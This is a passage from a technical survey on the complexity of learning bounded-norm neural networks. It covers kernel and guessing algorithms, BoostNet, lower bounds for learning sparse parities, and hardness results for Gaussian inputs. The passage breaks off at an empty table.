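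For two-layer networks of $k$ ReLUs with bounded weights, the resulting running time is $2^{O(\sqrt k/\varepsilon)}$ times a polynomial in $d$. The same technique fits the maximum of $k$ linear functions in time polynomial in $d$ when $k$ and $\varepsilon$ are constant. It also partially answers Bach's question about finding the single ReLU that best matches a set of targets, which is the hard step in building a network one unit at a time. The algorithm finds a predictor that scores within $\varepsilon$ of the best ReLU in time $2^{O(1/\varepsilon)}$ times a polynomial in $d$. This predictor is not a ReLU, so it cannot serve directly as the new unit.

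### Guessing what each unit computes

Zhang and colleagues, whose method of guessing scores finds a good halfspace for noisy data, extended that method to networks. Unlike the kernel method, it outputs a network from the class, and it needs no power series. The activation only has to take values between $-1$ and 1 and have slope at most 1. For a network with one hidden layer, the algorithm works as follows, where $\tau$ is an accuracy parameter:

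1. Draw about $2/\tau^2$ examples.
2. For each of $1/\tau^2$ hidden units, guess the unit's score on each of these examples at random, and fit the unit's incoming weights to the guesses by least squares, within the norm limit.
3. Guess the network's output on each example at random, and fit the output weights to these guesses by least squares, keeping their $\ell_1$ norm at most $B$.
4. Repeat many times and keep the network with the lowest loss on all the data.

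For deeper networks, the second step builds a shallower network for each unit in the same way.

A small sample is enough because, by the Rademacher bound, the loss on the sample is close to the loss on all the data for every network in the class at once. A network whose outputs on the sample roughly match those of the best network therefore has nearly as low a loss on all the data. A small number of units is enough because the $\ell_1$ limit makes the best network's output $B$ times a weighted average of its units' outputs, with some signs flipped. Averaging $s$ units drawn at random according to those weights, with the same signs and factor $B$, approximates this output with a mean squared error of at most $B^2/s$, so $1/\tau^2$ units can replace an unlimited number.

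The final loss exceeds the minimum by at most $(2L+9)\,\tau S B^L$, where $S$ is the steepest slope of the loss. All the guesses have to be close in the same repetition, which takes about $(4/\tau)^{2/\tau^4}$ repetitions for two layers. With $B = S = 1$ and an allowed excess of 0.1, $\tau$ is $1/130$ and the number of repetitions has about 1.55 billion digits. For $L$ layers, the exponent grows as $(1/\tau^2)^L$. The abstract of the published version, *On the Learnability of Fully-Connected Neural Networks* (2017), gives a better running time, exponential in $1/\varepsilon^2$. Under either bound, the running time is polynomial in $d$ and $m$ for fixed $\varepsilon$, $B$ and $L$. No proper learner can run in time polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ unless RP = NP, because learning single-layer networks includes the halfspace problem that Zhang and colleagues proved hard.

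### Turning a margin into accuracy

The guessing algorithm's running time is exponential in $1/\varepsilon$, so it is impractical for small errors. If some network in the class separates the data with margin $\gamma$, however, the learner can run the algorithm at a fixed, modest accuracy and reach a small error by boosting. This method, which Zhang and colleagues call BoostNet, requires an odd activation, meaning that $\sigma(-a) = -\sigma(a)$.

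Boosting needs a weak predictor that does better than chance however one reweights the examples, and a margin guarantees that one exists. Let $f = \sum_j a_j\,\sigma(g_j)$ be the separating network, where the $g_j$ are networks with one layer fewer, and let $\alpha_i$ be any nonnegative weights on the examples that sum to 1. Then

$$\gamma \;\le\; \sum_i \alpha_i y_i f(x_i) \;=\; \sum_j a_j \sum_i \alpha_i y_i\,\sigma(g_j(x_i)) \;\le\; B\,\max_j \Big|\sum_i \alpha_i y_i\,\sigma(g_j(x_i))\Big|.$$

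Therefore at least one $g_j$, or its negation, has a weighted correlation of at least $\gamma/B$ with the labels. For a predictor that outputs only $+1$ or $-1$, a correlation of 0.1 means a weighted error of 45%.

The learner doesn't know $g_j$, but the guessing algorithm can find a shallower network whose correlation is within $\gamma/(2B)$ of the best, which leaves a correlation of at least $\gamma/(2B)$. The accuracy it needs depends on $\gamma$ and $B$ but not on $\varepsilon$ or $d$. BoostNet adds this network as a new unit, gives more weight to the examples that the sum so far gets wrong, and repeats for

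$$T = \left\lceil \frac{16B^2\ln(m+1)}{\gamma^2} \right\rceil$$

rounds. The average of $e^{-y_i f(x_i)}$ over the examples shrinks by a constant factor in each round and is at most $1/(m+1)^2$ at the end. A single misclassified example would contribute at least $1/m$ to this average, so there are none. The spare factor leaves room for a margin: after rescaling to norm $B$, the final network classifies every training example with margin at least $\gamma/16$.

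The usual margin bound then limits the error on new inputs, and the number of examples needed grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$. With two layers, $B = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, about 21 million examples guarantee an error of at most 10%, and BoostNet adds one hidden unit in each of about 27,000 rounds. The total time is polynomial in $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$, but the factor that depends on $\gamma$ is enormous, since the theorem's guarantee for a single round requires about $10^{142{,}500}$ guesses.

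The kernel method also takes time polynomial in $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$ for constant $B$, and it does not need a margin. Unlike the kernel method, BoostNet outputs a network and allows activations that have no convergent power series.

### The cost of a small margin

Zhang and colleagues show that no algorithm can learn two-layer networks with margin $\gamma$ in time polynomial in $d$, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\gamma$, again by assuming that intersections of halfspaces are hard to learn. This time the norm bound is fixed at $B = 2$, so the difficulty has to come from the margin. For ReLU units, each halfspace needs only one unit, which is zero when the test succeeds:

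$$f(x) = \frac{c}{4} - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \max\big(0,\, -c \cdot \text{score}_i\big).$$

A failed test has a score of at most $-1/2$ and contributes at least $c/2$ to the sum, so $f(x)$ is $c/4$ inside the intersection and at most $-c/4$ outside. The constant $c$ must be small enough to keep the incoming weights within the norm limit, and the $k$ output weights must then be scaled down to sum to at most 2. For $d = 100$, $k = 5$ and weights of $\pm1$, $c$ is about 0.02 and the margin is about 0.002. In general $1/\gamma$ is polynomial in $d$, so a running time polynomial in $1/\gamma$ would contradict the lattice assumption. A similar construction works for the activation that clips its score to the range from $-1$ to 1. This activation is an odd function, so BoostNet covers it.

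The 2017 abstract describes the exponential dependence on $1/\gamma$ as unimprovable, but the proposition in the preprint rules out only polynomial dependence. Under Tiegel's stronger assumption, the argument for $B$ also gives a lower bound of $2^{(1/\gamma)^c}$ for some constant $c > 0$.

### Randomly flipped labels

If each label is wrong independently with probability $\eta < 1/2$, no small network separates the observed data, so BoostNet cannot start. Zhang and colleagues first clean the labels, using the recursive kernel method with a loss designed to cancel the noise. This loss falls linearly as the score times the observed label rises to $\gamma$. Beyond $\gamma$, its slope is multiplied by $\eta/(1-\eta)$, which is 1/9 at 10% noise. Averaged over the random flips, the loss is zero where the score has the true label's sign and magnitude at least $\gamma$, and positive everywhere else.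 A predictor that nearly minimises this average therefore agrees with the true labels on almost all inputs.

The learner then draws a fresh sample of $m$ inputs and labels them with this predictor. If the predictor's error is well below $1/m$, all of the new labels are probably right, and BoostNet trains on clean data. For erf units and constant $L$, $B$, $\gamma$ and $\eta$, the procedure takes time polynomial in $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$. The kernel predictor is already accurate, so BoostNet only turns it into a network. The argument depends on a known, constant flip rate and does not extend to adversarial noise.

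### A simulation with noisy parities

Zhang and colleagues tested BoostNet on parity functions, a standard hard case for learning from noisy labels. Each input had 50 random $\pm1$ bits and a constant coordinate. The label was the product of an unknown set of $p$ of these bits, flipped with probability 0.1, so the best possible error was 10%. They used 25,000 points for training, 5,000 for validation and 20,000 for testing. They compared a two-layer BoostNet with tanh units and $B = 10$ against the same architecture trained by backpropagation, with a 1990 scheme for the initial weights and a 1993 optimiser. They ran each method ten times and kept the best result.

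For $p = 2$, both BoostNet and backpropagation learned the function with a few hidden units. For $p = 5$, BoostNet learned it with fewer than 50 hidden units, while backpropagation did no better than chance.

This is weak evidence about the theorem. BoostNet used one random guess on ten examples per round, while the theorem requires an astronomical number of guesses on a much larger sample. The labels were noisy, so the margin assumption failed on the training set, and the description of the experiment does not mention the label-cleaning stage. The problem is also small enough to solve by brute force. There are about 2.1 million ways to choose 5 bits out of 50, and checking each against all 25,000 training points takes around 50 billion simple operations, which an ordinary computer can do easily.

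Nor does the failure of backpropagation show that gradient methods cannot learn such functions. The gradient bound in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) applies when the number of hidden bits is at least $72\ln(6nd\sigma)$, where $n$ is the number of units, $d$ the number of inputs and $\sigma$ a scale parameter. With 50 units, 50 inputs and $\sigma = 1$, that is about 690 bits, far more than 5. The simulation does suggest that adding units one at a time, each trained on reweighted data, can succeed where one older optimiser gets stuck. Two parity degrees at a single dimension and sample size are too few to show how either method scales.

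### Later work

In *Learning Deep ResNet Blocks Sequentially using Boosting Theory*, Huang, Ash and colleagues (2017) prove a boosting guarantee for residual networks, in which each block adds its output to its input. Their weak classifiers are two-layer modules that combine into a deep residual network, whereas BoostNet grows only the last hidden layer.

Most later progress on norm-bounded classes came from kernels and polynomial approximation. *Learning Neural Networks with Two Nonlinear Layers in Polynomial Time* (2017) departs from the usual kernel approach by dropping the explicit norm constraint from the training problem. It still assumes that the target network has bounded weight vectors, on the grounds that common training methods start with hidden weight vectors of length 1 and use normalisation or regularisation to keep them from growing.

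By 2025 the best known running times for arbitrary distributions on the unit ball were those that Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, list when all weight bounds are constant:

| Class | Time, up to a polynomial in $d$ |
|---|---|
| One hidden layer of sigmoids | Polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ |
| One ReLU | $2^{O(1/\varepsilon)}$ |
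| Sigmoid networks of depth $L$ | $2^{O((\log 1/\varepsilon)^{L-1})}$ |
| Depth $L$, any activations of slope at most 1 | $2^{\tilde O(k^{1.5}\,2^{L-1}/\varepsilon)}$ |

In the last row, $k$ is the number of units in the first hidden layer, so the running time again depends on the width, a dependence the $\ell_1$ bound had removed. For sigmoid networks of depth 3 and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the factor is about $2^{44}$ if the hidden constant is 1.

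Chandrasekaran and colleagues achieve the same running times when the training and test data may come from different distributions. Their learner also receives unlabelled test inputs. It fits a kernel predictor to the training data, then compares how the kernel features vary together on the two sets of inputs. If the features vary much more in some direction on the test inputs, it outputs no predictor. Otherwise its test error is at most the best achievable training error, plus the lowest combined error that any one network has on the two distributions, plus $\varepsilon$. The test inputs can be arbitrary, but the tails of the kernel features on the training inputs cannot be too heavy.

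Other work changes the norm or the target. *From Boltzmann Machines to Neural Networks and Back Again* (Goel, Klivans and Koehler) bounds each input coordinate instead of the input's length, and gives algorithms for two-layer networks that are nearly optimal if learning sparse parities with noise is hard. *Most Neural Networks Are Almost Learnable* (2023) allows any input distribution on a sphere but draws the target's weights at random, as one would before training. For any fixed depth and $\varepsilon$, low-degree polynomials approximate such networks well enough to learn them in polynomial time. This result covers networks whose $\ell_1$ norm is not constant. A unit with 1,000 random incoming weights of variance 1/1,000 has an $\ell_1$ norm of about 25, and the norm grows as the square root of the width.

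The statistical guarantees have changed little, and *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) still presents the width-free bound of Golowich and colleagues as standard. Algorithms that avoid a running time exponential in the norm or the accuracy usually make an assumption about the inputs, most often that they are Gaussian. Under that assumption, *Learning Deep ReLU Networks Is Fixed-Parameter Tractable* (2020) gives a running time that is a fixed polynomial in $d$ at any depth, and *Polynomial Learning of Positive ReLU Networks under Gaussian Inputs* (2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for sums of ReLUs with positive weights.

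## Sparse parity functions

A sparse parity function depends on only $k$ of its $d$ input bits. If the bits are $\pm1$ and $S$ is the hidden set of relevant positions, the label is the product

$$\chi_S(x) = \prod_{i\in S} x_i,$$

which is $-1$ when an odd number of the relevant bits are $-1$. A network of small norm computes this function with a large margin, and a few dozen examples are enough to identify it. But a learner that sees only averages over the data needs an amount of work that grows roughly as $d^k$. The examples below mostly use $d = 100$ and $k = 5$, which gives 75,287,520 possible subsets. The learner knows $k$, and the inputs are uniformly random unless stated otherwise.

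### A parity as a two-layer network

The label depends only on the sum $s$ of the relevant bits. As $s$ rises from $-k$ to $k$ in steps of 2, the label alternates between $+1$ and $-1$. A zigzag line with slopes $\pm1$ passes through all of these points, and $k$ ReLUs are enough to draw it:

$$f(x) = (-1)^k\Big[1 - \max(0,\, s+k) + 2\sum_{j=1}^{k-1} (-1)^{j+1}\max(0,\, s+k-2j)\Big].$$

For $k = 3$, $f$ takes the values $-1, 1, -1, 1$ at $s = -3, -1, 1, 3$, which match the parity. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) state in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that the minimum width of a ReLU network that computes a $k$-bit parity is $k$.

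For $k = 5$, the five units have incoming $\ell_1$ norms of 10, 8, 6, 6 and 8, including biases. The first unit has an outgoing weight of size 1 and the others have outgoing weights of size 2, so they contribute 66 to the path norm. The output bias adds 1, for a total of 67. In general the path norm is a little under $3k^2$. The margin is 1 because $f$ equals the label. Neither the path norm nor the margin depends on $d$.

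The width-free bound of Golowich and colleagues then gives a sample size that grows only with the logarithm of $d$. To bring the Rademacher complexity down to 0.1, which guarantees an error of roughly 20%, it asks for

$$m = \frac{4 \cdot 67^2 \cdot (3 + \ln d)}{0.01}$$

examples. That is 13.7 million for $d = 100$ and 30 million for $d$ equal to a million.

These constants are very loose. Two different parities disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a wrong one fits $m$ noise-free examples with probability $2^{-m}$. With 33 examples, the chance that any of the 75 million wrong subsets fits is at most $75{,}287{,}520 \times 2^{-33} \approx 0.9\%$. So 33 examples identify the right subset with 99% probability, while the norm bound requires 400,000 times as many for a weaker guarantee. The norm bound grows as $k^4\log d$, whereas counting subsets gives a bound of only about $k \log d$.

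Whether the norm is small depends on its definition. The kernel and guessing methods for deep networks assume inputs of Euclidean length at most 1. Scaling $\pm1$ inputs to that length shrinks every coordinate to $\pm1/\sqrt d$, so the incoming weights have to grow by a factor of $\sqrt d$. Their $\ell_2$ norm, excluding the biases, is then $\sqrt{kd}$, about 22 in the example. Because this norm grows with $d$, the theorems for constant norm do not apply.

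### The statistical query lower bound

Let each statistical query ask for the average of some function $q(x,y)$ with values between $-1$ and 1, to within the tolerance $\tau$. Because $y$ is $\pm1$, every such function has the form $q(x,y) = a(x) + y\,b(x)$, where $b$ also lies between $-1$ and 1. If the hidden subset is $S$, the true answer is

$$\mathbb{E}[a(x)] + \mathbb{E}[\chi_S(x)\,b(x)],$$

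and only the second term depends on $S$.

Parities are orthogonal. For two different subsets, the product $\chi_S\chi_{S'}$ is the parity of the bits that belong to exactly one of them, and this averages to zero. The average of $\chi_S^2$ is 1. The parities therefore behave like perpendicular unit vectors, the second term is the projection of $b$ onto one of them, and by Pythagoras

$$\sum_S \big(\mathbb{E}[\chi_S(x)\,b(x)]\big)^2 \le \mathbb{E}[b(x)^2] \le 1.$$

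At most $1/\tau^2$ subsets can have a second term larger than $\tau$ in absolute value.

Suppose that the learner receives the answer $\mathbb{E}[a(x)]$ to every query. This is correct to within $\tau$ for all but $1/\tau^2$ subsets, so $Q$ queries eliminate at most $Q/\tau^2$ of them. If two subsets remain, the learner outputs the same predictor for both. They disagree on half of all inputs, so the predictor errs on at least a quarter of the inputs for one of them. A learner that always does better needs

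$$Q \ge \tau^2\left(\binom{d}{k} - 1\right).$$

In the example, a tolerance of 0.1 gives a lower bound of about 753,000 queries. Estimating an average to within $\tau$ takes about $1/\tau^2$ examples, so the number of queries times the number of examples used for each must be at least about 75 million. For fixed $k$ and $\tau$, the bound is of order $d^k$. It is nearly tight, because a learner can query the correlation of the label with each candidate parity in turn, which is 1 for the correct parity and 0 for all others.

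Gradient descent also works with averages, and each step on a network with $r$ weights is like $r$ queries. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, prove a corresponding limit on training. Suppose the network takes $T$ steps with gradients accurate to within $\tau$, and

$$\frac{rT}{\tau^2 p} \le \frac12\binom{d}{k}.$$

Then, for some parity, the whole training run is independent of the labels with probability at least $1-p$. For 1,000 weights, $\tau = 0.1$, $p = 1/2$ and $d = 100$, this rules out learning within 188 steps when $k = 5$ and within 43 million steps when $k = 10$. The theorem allows an adversary to choose the errors in the gradient, and real sampling errors do not resemble adversarial ones. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Abbe and co-authors extended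 such results to small-batch training, under limits on the batch size and the precision of the gradients.

### Solving equations instead

Individual examples contain information that is lost in averages. If we write the bits as 0 and 1 instead of $\pm1$, the label is the sum of the relevant bits modulo 2, so each example is a linear equation in $d$ unknowns $h_i$, where $h_i = 1$ if bit $i$ is relevant. Suppose $d = 3$ and the inputs 110, 011 and 111 have labels 1, 1 and 0. Adding the first and third equations gives $h_3 = 1$, then the second gives $h_2 = 0$ and the first gives $h_1 = 1$.

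With random inputs, $d + 7$ equations have a unique solution with probability above 99%, so 107 examples are enough for $d = 100$. Gaussian elimination finds the solution in about $d^3$ operations, whatever $k$ is. The blog post *The subset parity learning problem* gives the same cubic time with $2d$ examples. A statistical query learner cannot use Gaussian elimination, because adding two equations requires access to the individual examples.

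But elimination needs at least $d$ equations, more than the 33 examples that determine the answer. With 33 equations in 100 unknowns, at least $2^{67}$ solutions remain, and almost certainly only one of them has exactly five 1s. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method that finds this sparse solution when $k$ grows with $d$ and the number of examples stays close to $k\log d$. *On learning k-parities with and without noise* (2015) credits this open question to Blum in 1996.

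Elimination fails when labels are noisy. If each label is wrong with probability $\eta$, the sum of $t$ equations is right with probability $\frac12\left(1 + (1-2\eta)^t\right)$. At 10% noise, a sum of 20 equations is right 50.6% of the time, and elimination on 100 unknowns sums far more than 20 equations. Noise has much less effect on the amount of data needed. At 10% noise, fewer than 300 examples still identify the true subset with 99% probability, because it agrees with about 90% of the labels and every other subset agrees with about half.

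The best known algorithm for parities of any number of bits, by Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, groups examples that agree on a block of bits and adds them in pairs, so that each addition cancels the whole block. It takes time $2^{O(d/\log d)}$. *Fitting and Learning Basis-Restricted Propositional Formulas* (2026) contrasts this running time with the $2^{\Omega(d)}$ queries that a statistical query learner needs, and lists finding a polynomial-time algorithm as an open problem. *Memory-Sample Lower Bounds for Learning Parity with Noise* (2021) proves that if labels are correct with probability $\frac12 + \epsilon$, any learner, even one that sees individual examples, needs either memory of order $d^2/\epsilon$ or exponentially many examples.

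### The exponent for sparse noisy parities

When only $k$ bits matter, trying every subset of $k$ bits takes time $(d/k)^k$, up to a factor of the form $c^k$. According to *Generalizations of Matrix Multiplication can solve the Light Bulb Problem* (2023), the fastest known algorithms improve on this through the light bulb problem, which is to find the one correlated pair among $N$ random $\pm1$ vectors.

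A parity with even $k$ can be turned into this problem using $m$ noisy examples. Each set $T$ of $k/2$ positions gives two vectors of length $m$. The first holds the values of $\chi_T$ on the examples, and the second is the first multiplied entrywise by the labels. If $T$ and $T'$ together make up $S$, the first vector for $T$ and the second vector for $T'$ agree wherever the label is correct. Other pairs agree about half the time. For $d = 100$ and $k = 4$ there are 4,950 sets $T$. Comparing all pairs one at a time takes as long as trying every subset of $k$ positions, up to constants, but the comparisons are inner products, and fast matrix multiplication computes many of them at once.

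*Algorithms for Sparse LPN and LSPN Against Low-noise* (2024) reports that the best known running time at constant noise is about $(d/k)^{\omega k/3}$, where multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices takes about $n^\omega$ operations. It also gives a faster method for low noise. According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), OpenAI's models lowered the best upper bound on $\omega$ from 2.371177 to $9/4$ in October 2026. This reduces the exponent of $d/k$ from $0.79k$ to $0.75k$. For $d = 10{,}000$ and $k = 10$, ignoring constants, the time falls from $10^{23.7}$ to $10^{22.5}$, compared with $10^{30}$ for $(d/k)^k$.

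This gain has no practical use yet, since the original proof gives no matrix size at which the new method is competitive. Faster matrix multiplication also cannot lower the exponent any further. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes OpenAI's November proof that $\omega$ is exactly $9/4$. Other operations might still help, because *Generalizations of Matrix Multiplication can solve the Light Bulb Problem* shows that matrix multiplication is not the only operation that solves the light bulb problem.

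Every known algorithm for noisy sparse parities takes time $d^{ck}$ for some constant $c$. *Approximating the Number of Relevant Variables in a Parity Implies Proper Learning* (2024) describes finding a polynomial-time algorithm for any $k$ that grows with $d$, however slowly, as a long-standing open problem. It also proves that estimating how many bits are relevant is as hard as finding them. Barak and colleagues note that several cryptographic schemes rely on the hardness of noisy sparse parities, which Alekhnovich first conjectured in 2003.

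### Fixed kernels and trained networks

A kernel method's predictor, $\sum_i \alpha_i K(x_i, x)$, lies in a space of at most $m$ dimensions that the $m$ training inputs determine before the learner sees any labels. Because the parities are perpendicular unit vectors, the squares of their projections onto this space sum to at most $m$. Averaged over all subsets $S$ of size $k$, the squared error is therefore at least

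$$1 - \frac{m}{\binom{d}{k}},$$

whatever the labels and the choice of $\alpha$. Always predicting zero has a squared error of 1. With a million examples in the running example, a kernel method achieves 0.987 at best on average, and it needs about 38 million to reach one half.

The same limit applies to the kernels for halfspaces and deep networks. It also applies to very wide networks whose weights barely move during training, which behave like a fixed kernel called the neural tangent kernel. Edelman and colleagues credit Kamath and co-authors with the general result that any fixed kernel needs on the order of $d^k$ examples to reach low squared error.

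A network that can move its hidden weights may need far fewer examples than a kernel. For $k = 2$, the norm bound on the number of examples under weight decay grows in proportion to $d$, since the inputs have Euclidean length $\sqrt d$, while a kernel needs of order $d^2$. Wei, Lee, Liu and Ma proved a gap of this size in 2019 for a network trained to the optimum of a weight-decay objective, but their result doesn't bound the time needed to reach that optimum. Edelman and colleagues cite an analysis by Telgarsky in which gradient training learns two-bit parities from about $d/\varepsilon$ examples, but the network has to be exponentially wide.

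For larger $k$, Edelman and colleagues proved that width can replace data. They start each hidden unit with only $s$ nonzero weights. When $s$ is smaller than $k$, a unit happens to start on $s$ relevant bits with probability of order $(k/d)^s$, so about $(d/k)^s$ units make it likely that at least one does. The gradient of that unit then reveals the remaining bits from about $(d/k)^{k-s-1}$ examples, within a constant number of steps. For $d = 10{,}000$ and $k = 5$, setting the constants to 1:

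| Nonzero weights per unit | Hidden units | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 8 billion |
| 2 | 4 million | 4 million |
| 3 | 8 billion | 2,000 |

A kernel method would need about $4 \times 10^{17}$ examples to halve the squared error. In every row, the number of units times the number of examples is $(d/k)^{k-1}$. Multiplying by the $d$ weights in each unit gives about $d^k$ for fixed $k$, as the statistical query bound requires. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) describes a different trade-off, between the number of units and the precision of the gradients. In a single round of gradient queries, about $d^{k-1}$ units can identify any $k$-bit parity with gradients of constant precision, and a single unit can do so if the gradients are precise enough.

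### Where the gradient signal comes from

If a ReLU unit starts with weight 1 on every input bit and the network's output is still near zero, the first gradient for weight $w_i$ is proportional to the average of $y\,x_i$ over the examples that activate the unit. If bit $i$ is relevant, $y\,x_i$ is the parity of the other $k-1$ relevant bits, because $x_i^2 = 1$. If bit $i$ is irrelevant, $y\,x_i$ is a parity of $k+1$ bits. The unit's activation is slightly correlated with both parities, but much more with the shorter one. Barak and colleagues call this difference in correlation a Fourier gap.

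For $d = 101$ and $k = 4$, exact calculation gives correlations of about 0.0004 for a relevant bit and 0.00001 for an irrelevant one. The random error of an average over $m$ examples is about $0.7/\sqrt m$, so it takes about 3 million examples just to reduce the error to the size of the relevant bit's correlation. In general that correlation shrinks as $d^{-(k-1)/2}$, so the number of examples needed is of order $d^{k-1}$. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) recounts a matching conjecture that ordinary fully connected networks of bounded size need at least order $d^{k-1}$ gradient steps on fresh examples. Abbe and co-authors have proved it under extra assumptions, such as noise in the gradient.

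The same difficulty appears in the geometry of the loss. Furman and colleagues study tree tensor networks, which combine inputs through a tree of multiplication-like maps instead of ReLUs and can represent every parity. They prove, with the main theorems checked in Lean, that every local minimum with the smallest norm for its function is a global minimum. Training can still stall at saddle points, where the loss is flat although better solutions exist nearby. For the parity of all $n$ inputs, they find a saddle of order at least $n/2$, near which the loss falls no faster than the distance from it to the power $n/2$. With $n = 100$, moving a distance of 0.1 would lower the loss by roughly $10^{-50}$.

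### Experiments with gradient descent

Barak and colleagues trained 15 kinds of network, including two-layer ReLU networks with 10, 100 and 1,000 hidden units, on parities with $d$ of 10, 20 or 30 and $k$ of 2, 3 or 4. Each step used fresh examples, in batches of 1 to 1,024. They tried three loss functions, three ways of drawing the initial weights and four learning rates, with 25 trials of each combination. For every combination of the other settings, at least one learning rate led to 100% accuracy on 8,192 test inputs within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the trials. The exceptions were a small Transformer and networks with only $k$ hidden units, which needed batches of at least 16.

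In most runs the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then dropped suddenly. The evidence is against the drop being a lucky guess in a random search. A random guess is as likely to succeed early as late, but in a million trials no run finished much sooner than the typical one. Runs that shared their initial weights also took similar times even when they saw different examples. A signal that builds up slowly from the first step, as the Fourier gap does, would explain both observations.

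The power law $d^{\alpha k}$ fitted to the running times got worse at larger $d$. The instances are also small. The hardest has 27,405 subsets, which a computer can check almost instantly, so the results show that gradient descent adapts to $k$ but not that it beats exhaustive search. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025), which tests an optimiser designed to shorten the plateau, uses $(d,k)$ of $(400,2)$, $(100,3)$ and $(50,4)$. These have between 79,800 and 230,300 subsets, fewer than the 2.1 million in the BoostNet simulation.

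Edelman and colleagues trained two-layer networks on a fixed training set instead of fresh examples, with 50 runs for each combination of width and number of examples. Wider networks succeeded with fewer examples, as the paper's theorem suggests, and some networks fitted the training set long before their test error fell. Merrill and co-authors traced this delayed drop to rapid growth in the norm of a small group of neurons. Edelman and colleagues also tried wide networks with sparse initial weights on 16 tabular benchmarks, and these sometimes outperformed tuned random forests.

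More data does not always help when training steps are limited. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, compared a three-layer network with a three-block Transformer on parities in which half of the bits are relevant, with at least five runs per setting. After 10,000 steps, the three-layer network did better the more examples it had. The Transformer could do worse with more distinct examples, and a larger Transformer trained for 20,000 steps on 240,000 examples did worse than a smaller one trained for 10,000 steps on 8,000. Its training accuracy was also low, so the problem was slow optimisation rather than a failure to generalise. When Paren increased the steps in proportion to the data, so that the Transformer saw each example about 320 times, the effect shrank but did not disappear.

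Twenty-five examples are enough to identify the subset in a noise-free parity of 10 bits out of 20 with 99% probability, and every training set here has far more than that. The comparison between the two architectures is less reliable than the comparison between data sizes, because the Transformer had about 35 times as many parameters, a lower learning rate and different regularisation.

### Inputs that are not uniform

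The lower bounds rely on uniformly random inputs, and other distributions can make sparse parities easy to learn. Suppose each bit is independently 1 with probability 5% and 0 otherwise. With $k = 5$, the correlation between the label and $(-1)^{x_i}$ is $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$ for a relevant bit and $0.9^6 \approx 0.53$ for an irrelevant one. For $d = 100$, averaging over about 5,100 examples is enough to tell all the relevant bits from the irrelevant ones with 99% confidence. This method fails on uniformly random bits because both correlations are zero.

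Larue, Dufrène and colleagues (2026), in *Learning High-Dimensional Parity Functions with Product Networks using Gradient Descent*, use inputs of this kind, in which most bits are off. Their neurons multiply their inputs instead of adding them, which suits parity because it is itself a product, and they report efficient learning by gradient descent. Hidden structure in the inputs can also help. In *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (2026), the label is the product of three hidden bits, and the inputs fall into clusters that depend on those bits. A two-layer ReLU network with 1,000 hidden units, trained by ordinary stochastic gradient descent on 300-dimensional inputs, reached a test error below 5%.

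## Bounded-weight networks on Gaussian inputs

In most of the hardness proofs so far, an adversary chooses the distribution of the inputs, which are typically strings of bits that encode ciphertexts or logical clauses. To test whether the hardness comes from the inputs rather than the networks, researchers usually assume Gaussian inputs, whose $d$ coordinates are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The learner knows this distribution but not the network, and must achieve an average squared error of at most $\varepsilon$.

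The weights also need a limit. The difference $\max(0, 1000z) - \max(0, 1000z - 1)$ is 0 when $z$ is negative and 1 when $z$ is above 0.001, so it turns a Gaussian coordinate into a random bit. A network that starts with such units and then computes a hard function of the bits is a hard function of Gaussian inputs, except where some coordinate lies between 0 and 0.001. With 100 coordinates, about 4% of inputs are exceptions. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, note that hardness on Gaussian inputs is trivial to prove if weights can be arbitrarily large, because the exceptions can then be made as rare as one likes. If the weights are at most polynomial in $d$, a learner with enough examples will see some exceptions, so the proof has to account for their labels.

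### Units that cancel

In 2020, Goel et al. and Diakonikolas et al. proved superpolynomial lower bounds for learners that use only correlational queries to learn networks with one hidden layer on Gaussian inputs. Zhao gives the bound as $d^{\Omega(\log k)}$ for networks with $k$ units.

The hard networks rely on positive and negative units cancelling, which is easiest to see in the plane. Four ReLUs with output weights $\pm1$ can compute $|x_1| - |x_2|$. Rotating the plane by 90° flips the sign of this function, so its average and its correlation with any linear function are both zero. Similarly, if 20 ReLUs are placed at equal angles around a circle, with output weights alternating between $+1$ and $-1$, rotating the plane by 18° flips the sign of their weighted sum. On a circle, a polynomial of degree below 10 is a sum of waves with fewer than 10 periods, and none of these waves correlates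 with a function that has this symmetry.

If the plane is hidden in 100 dimensions, a correlational learner gets no signal from polynomials of degree below 10, and there are about 43 trillion monomials of degree 10. The weights are not extreme, since every unit has an incoming weight vector of length 1 and an outgoing weight of size 1, for a norm of 20. The network's typical output is about 0.13. At this norm, the Frobenius bound of Golowich and colleagues guarantees that a moderate amount of data, about 2.8 billion examples, is enough to bring the Rademacher complexity down to 0.01.

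These lower bounds do not rule out other kinds of learners. The same kind of argument gives a correlational lower bound for certain orthogonal polynomials, but Chen and colleagues note that algorithms using general statistical queries learn those polynomials much faster. Vempala and Wilmes showed that if any two functions in a class almost never agree on a random input, polynomially many general queries are enough to learn the class from exact labels. The bounds also do not strictly apply to stochastic gradient descent, which processes individual examples. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) describes the link between statistical query bounds and stochastic gradient descent as a heuristic. It mentions a problem for which the statistical query bounds predict that the number of examples must be polynomial in $d$, but stochastic gradient descent needs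 only on the order of $\log d$.

When the number of units is constant, polynomial-time algorithms exist for output weights of either sign. The best of them runs in time $(dk/\varepsilon)^{O(k)}$, so the degree of the polynomial grows with the number of units.

### Positive output weights

If all output weights are positive, the units cannot cancel. Chen and colleagues still listed the learning of such sums in polynomial time as an open problem in 2022. The best running times for $k$ units improved as follows:

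| Year | Running time |
|---|---|
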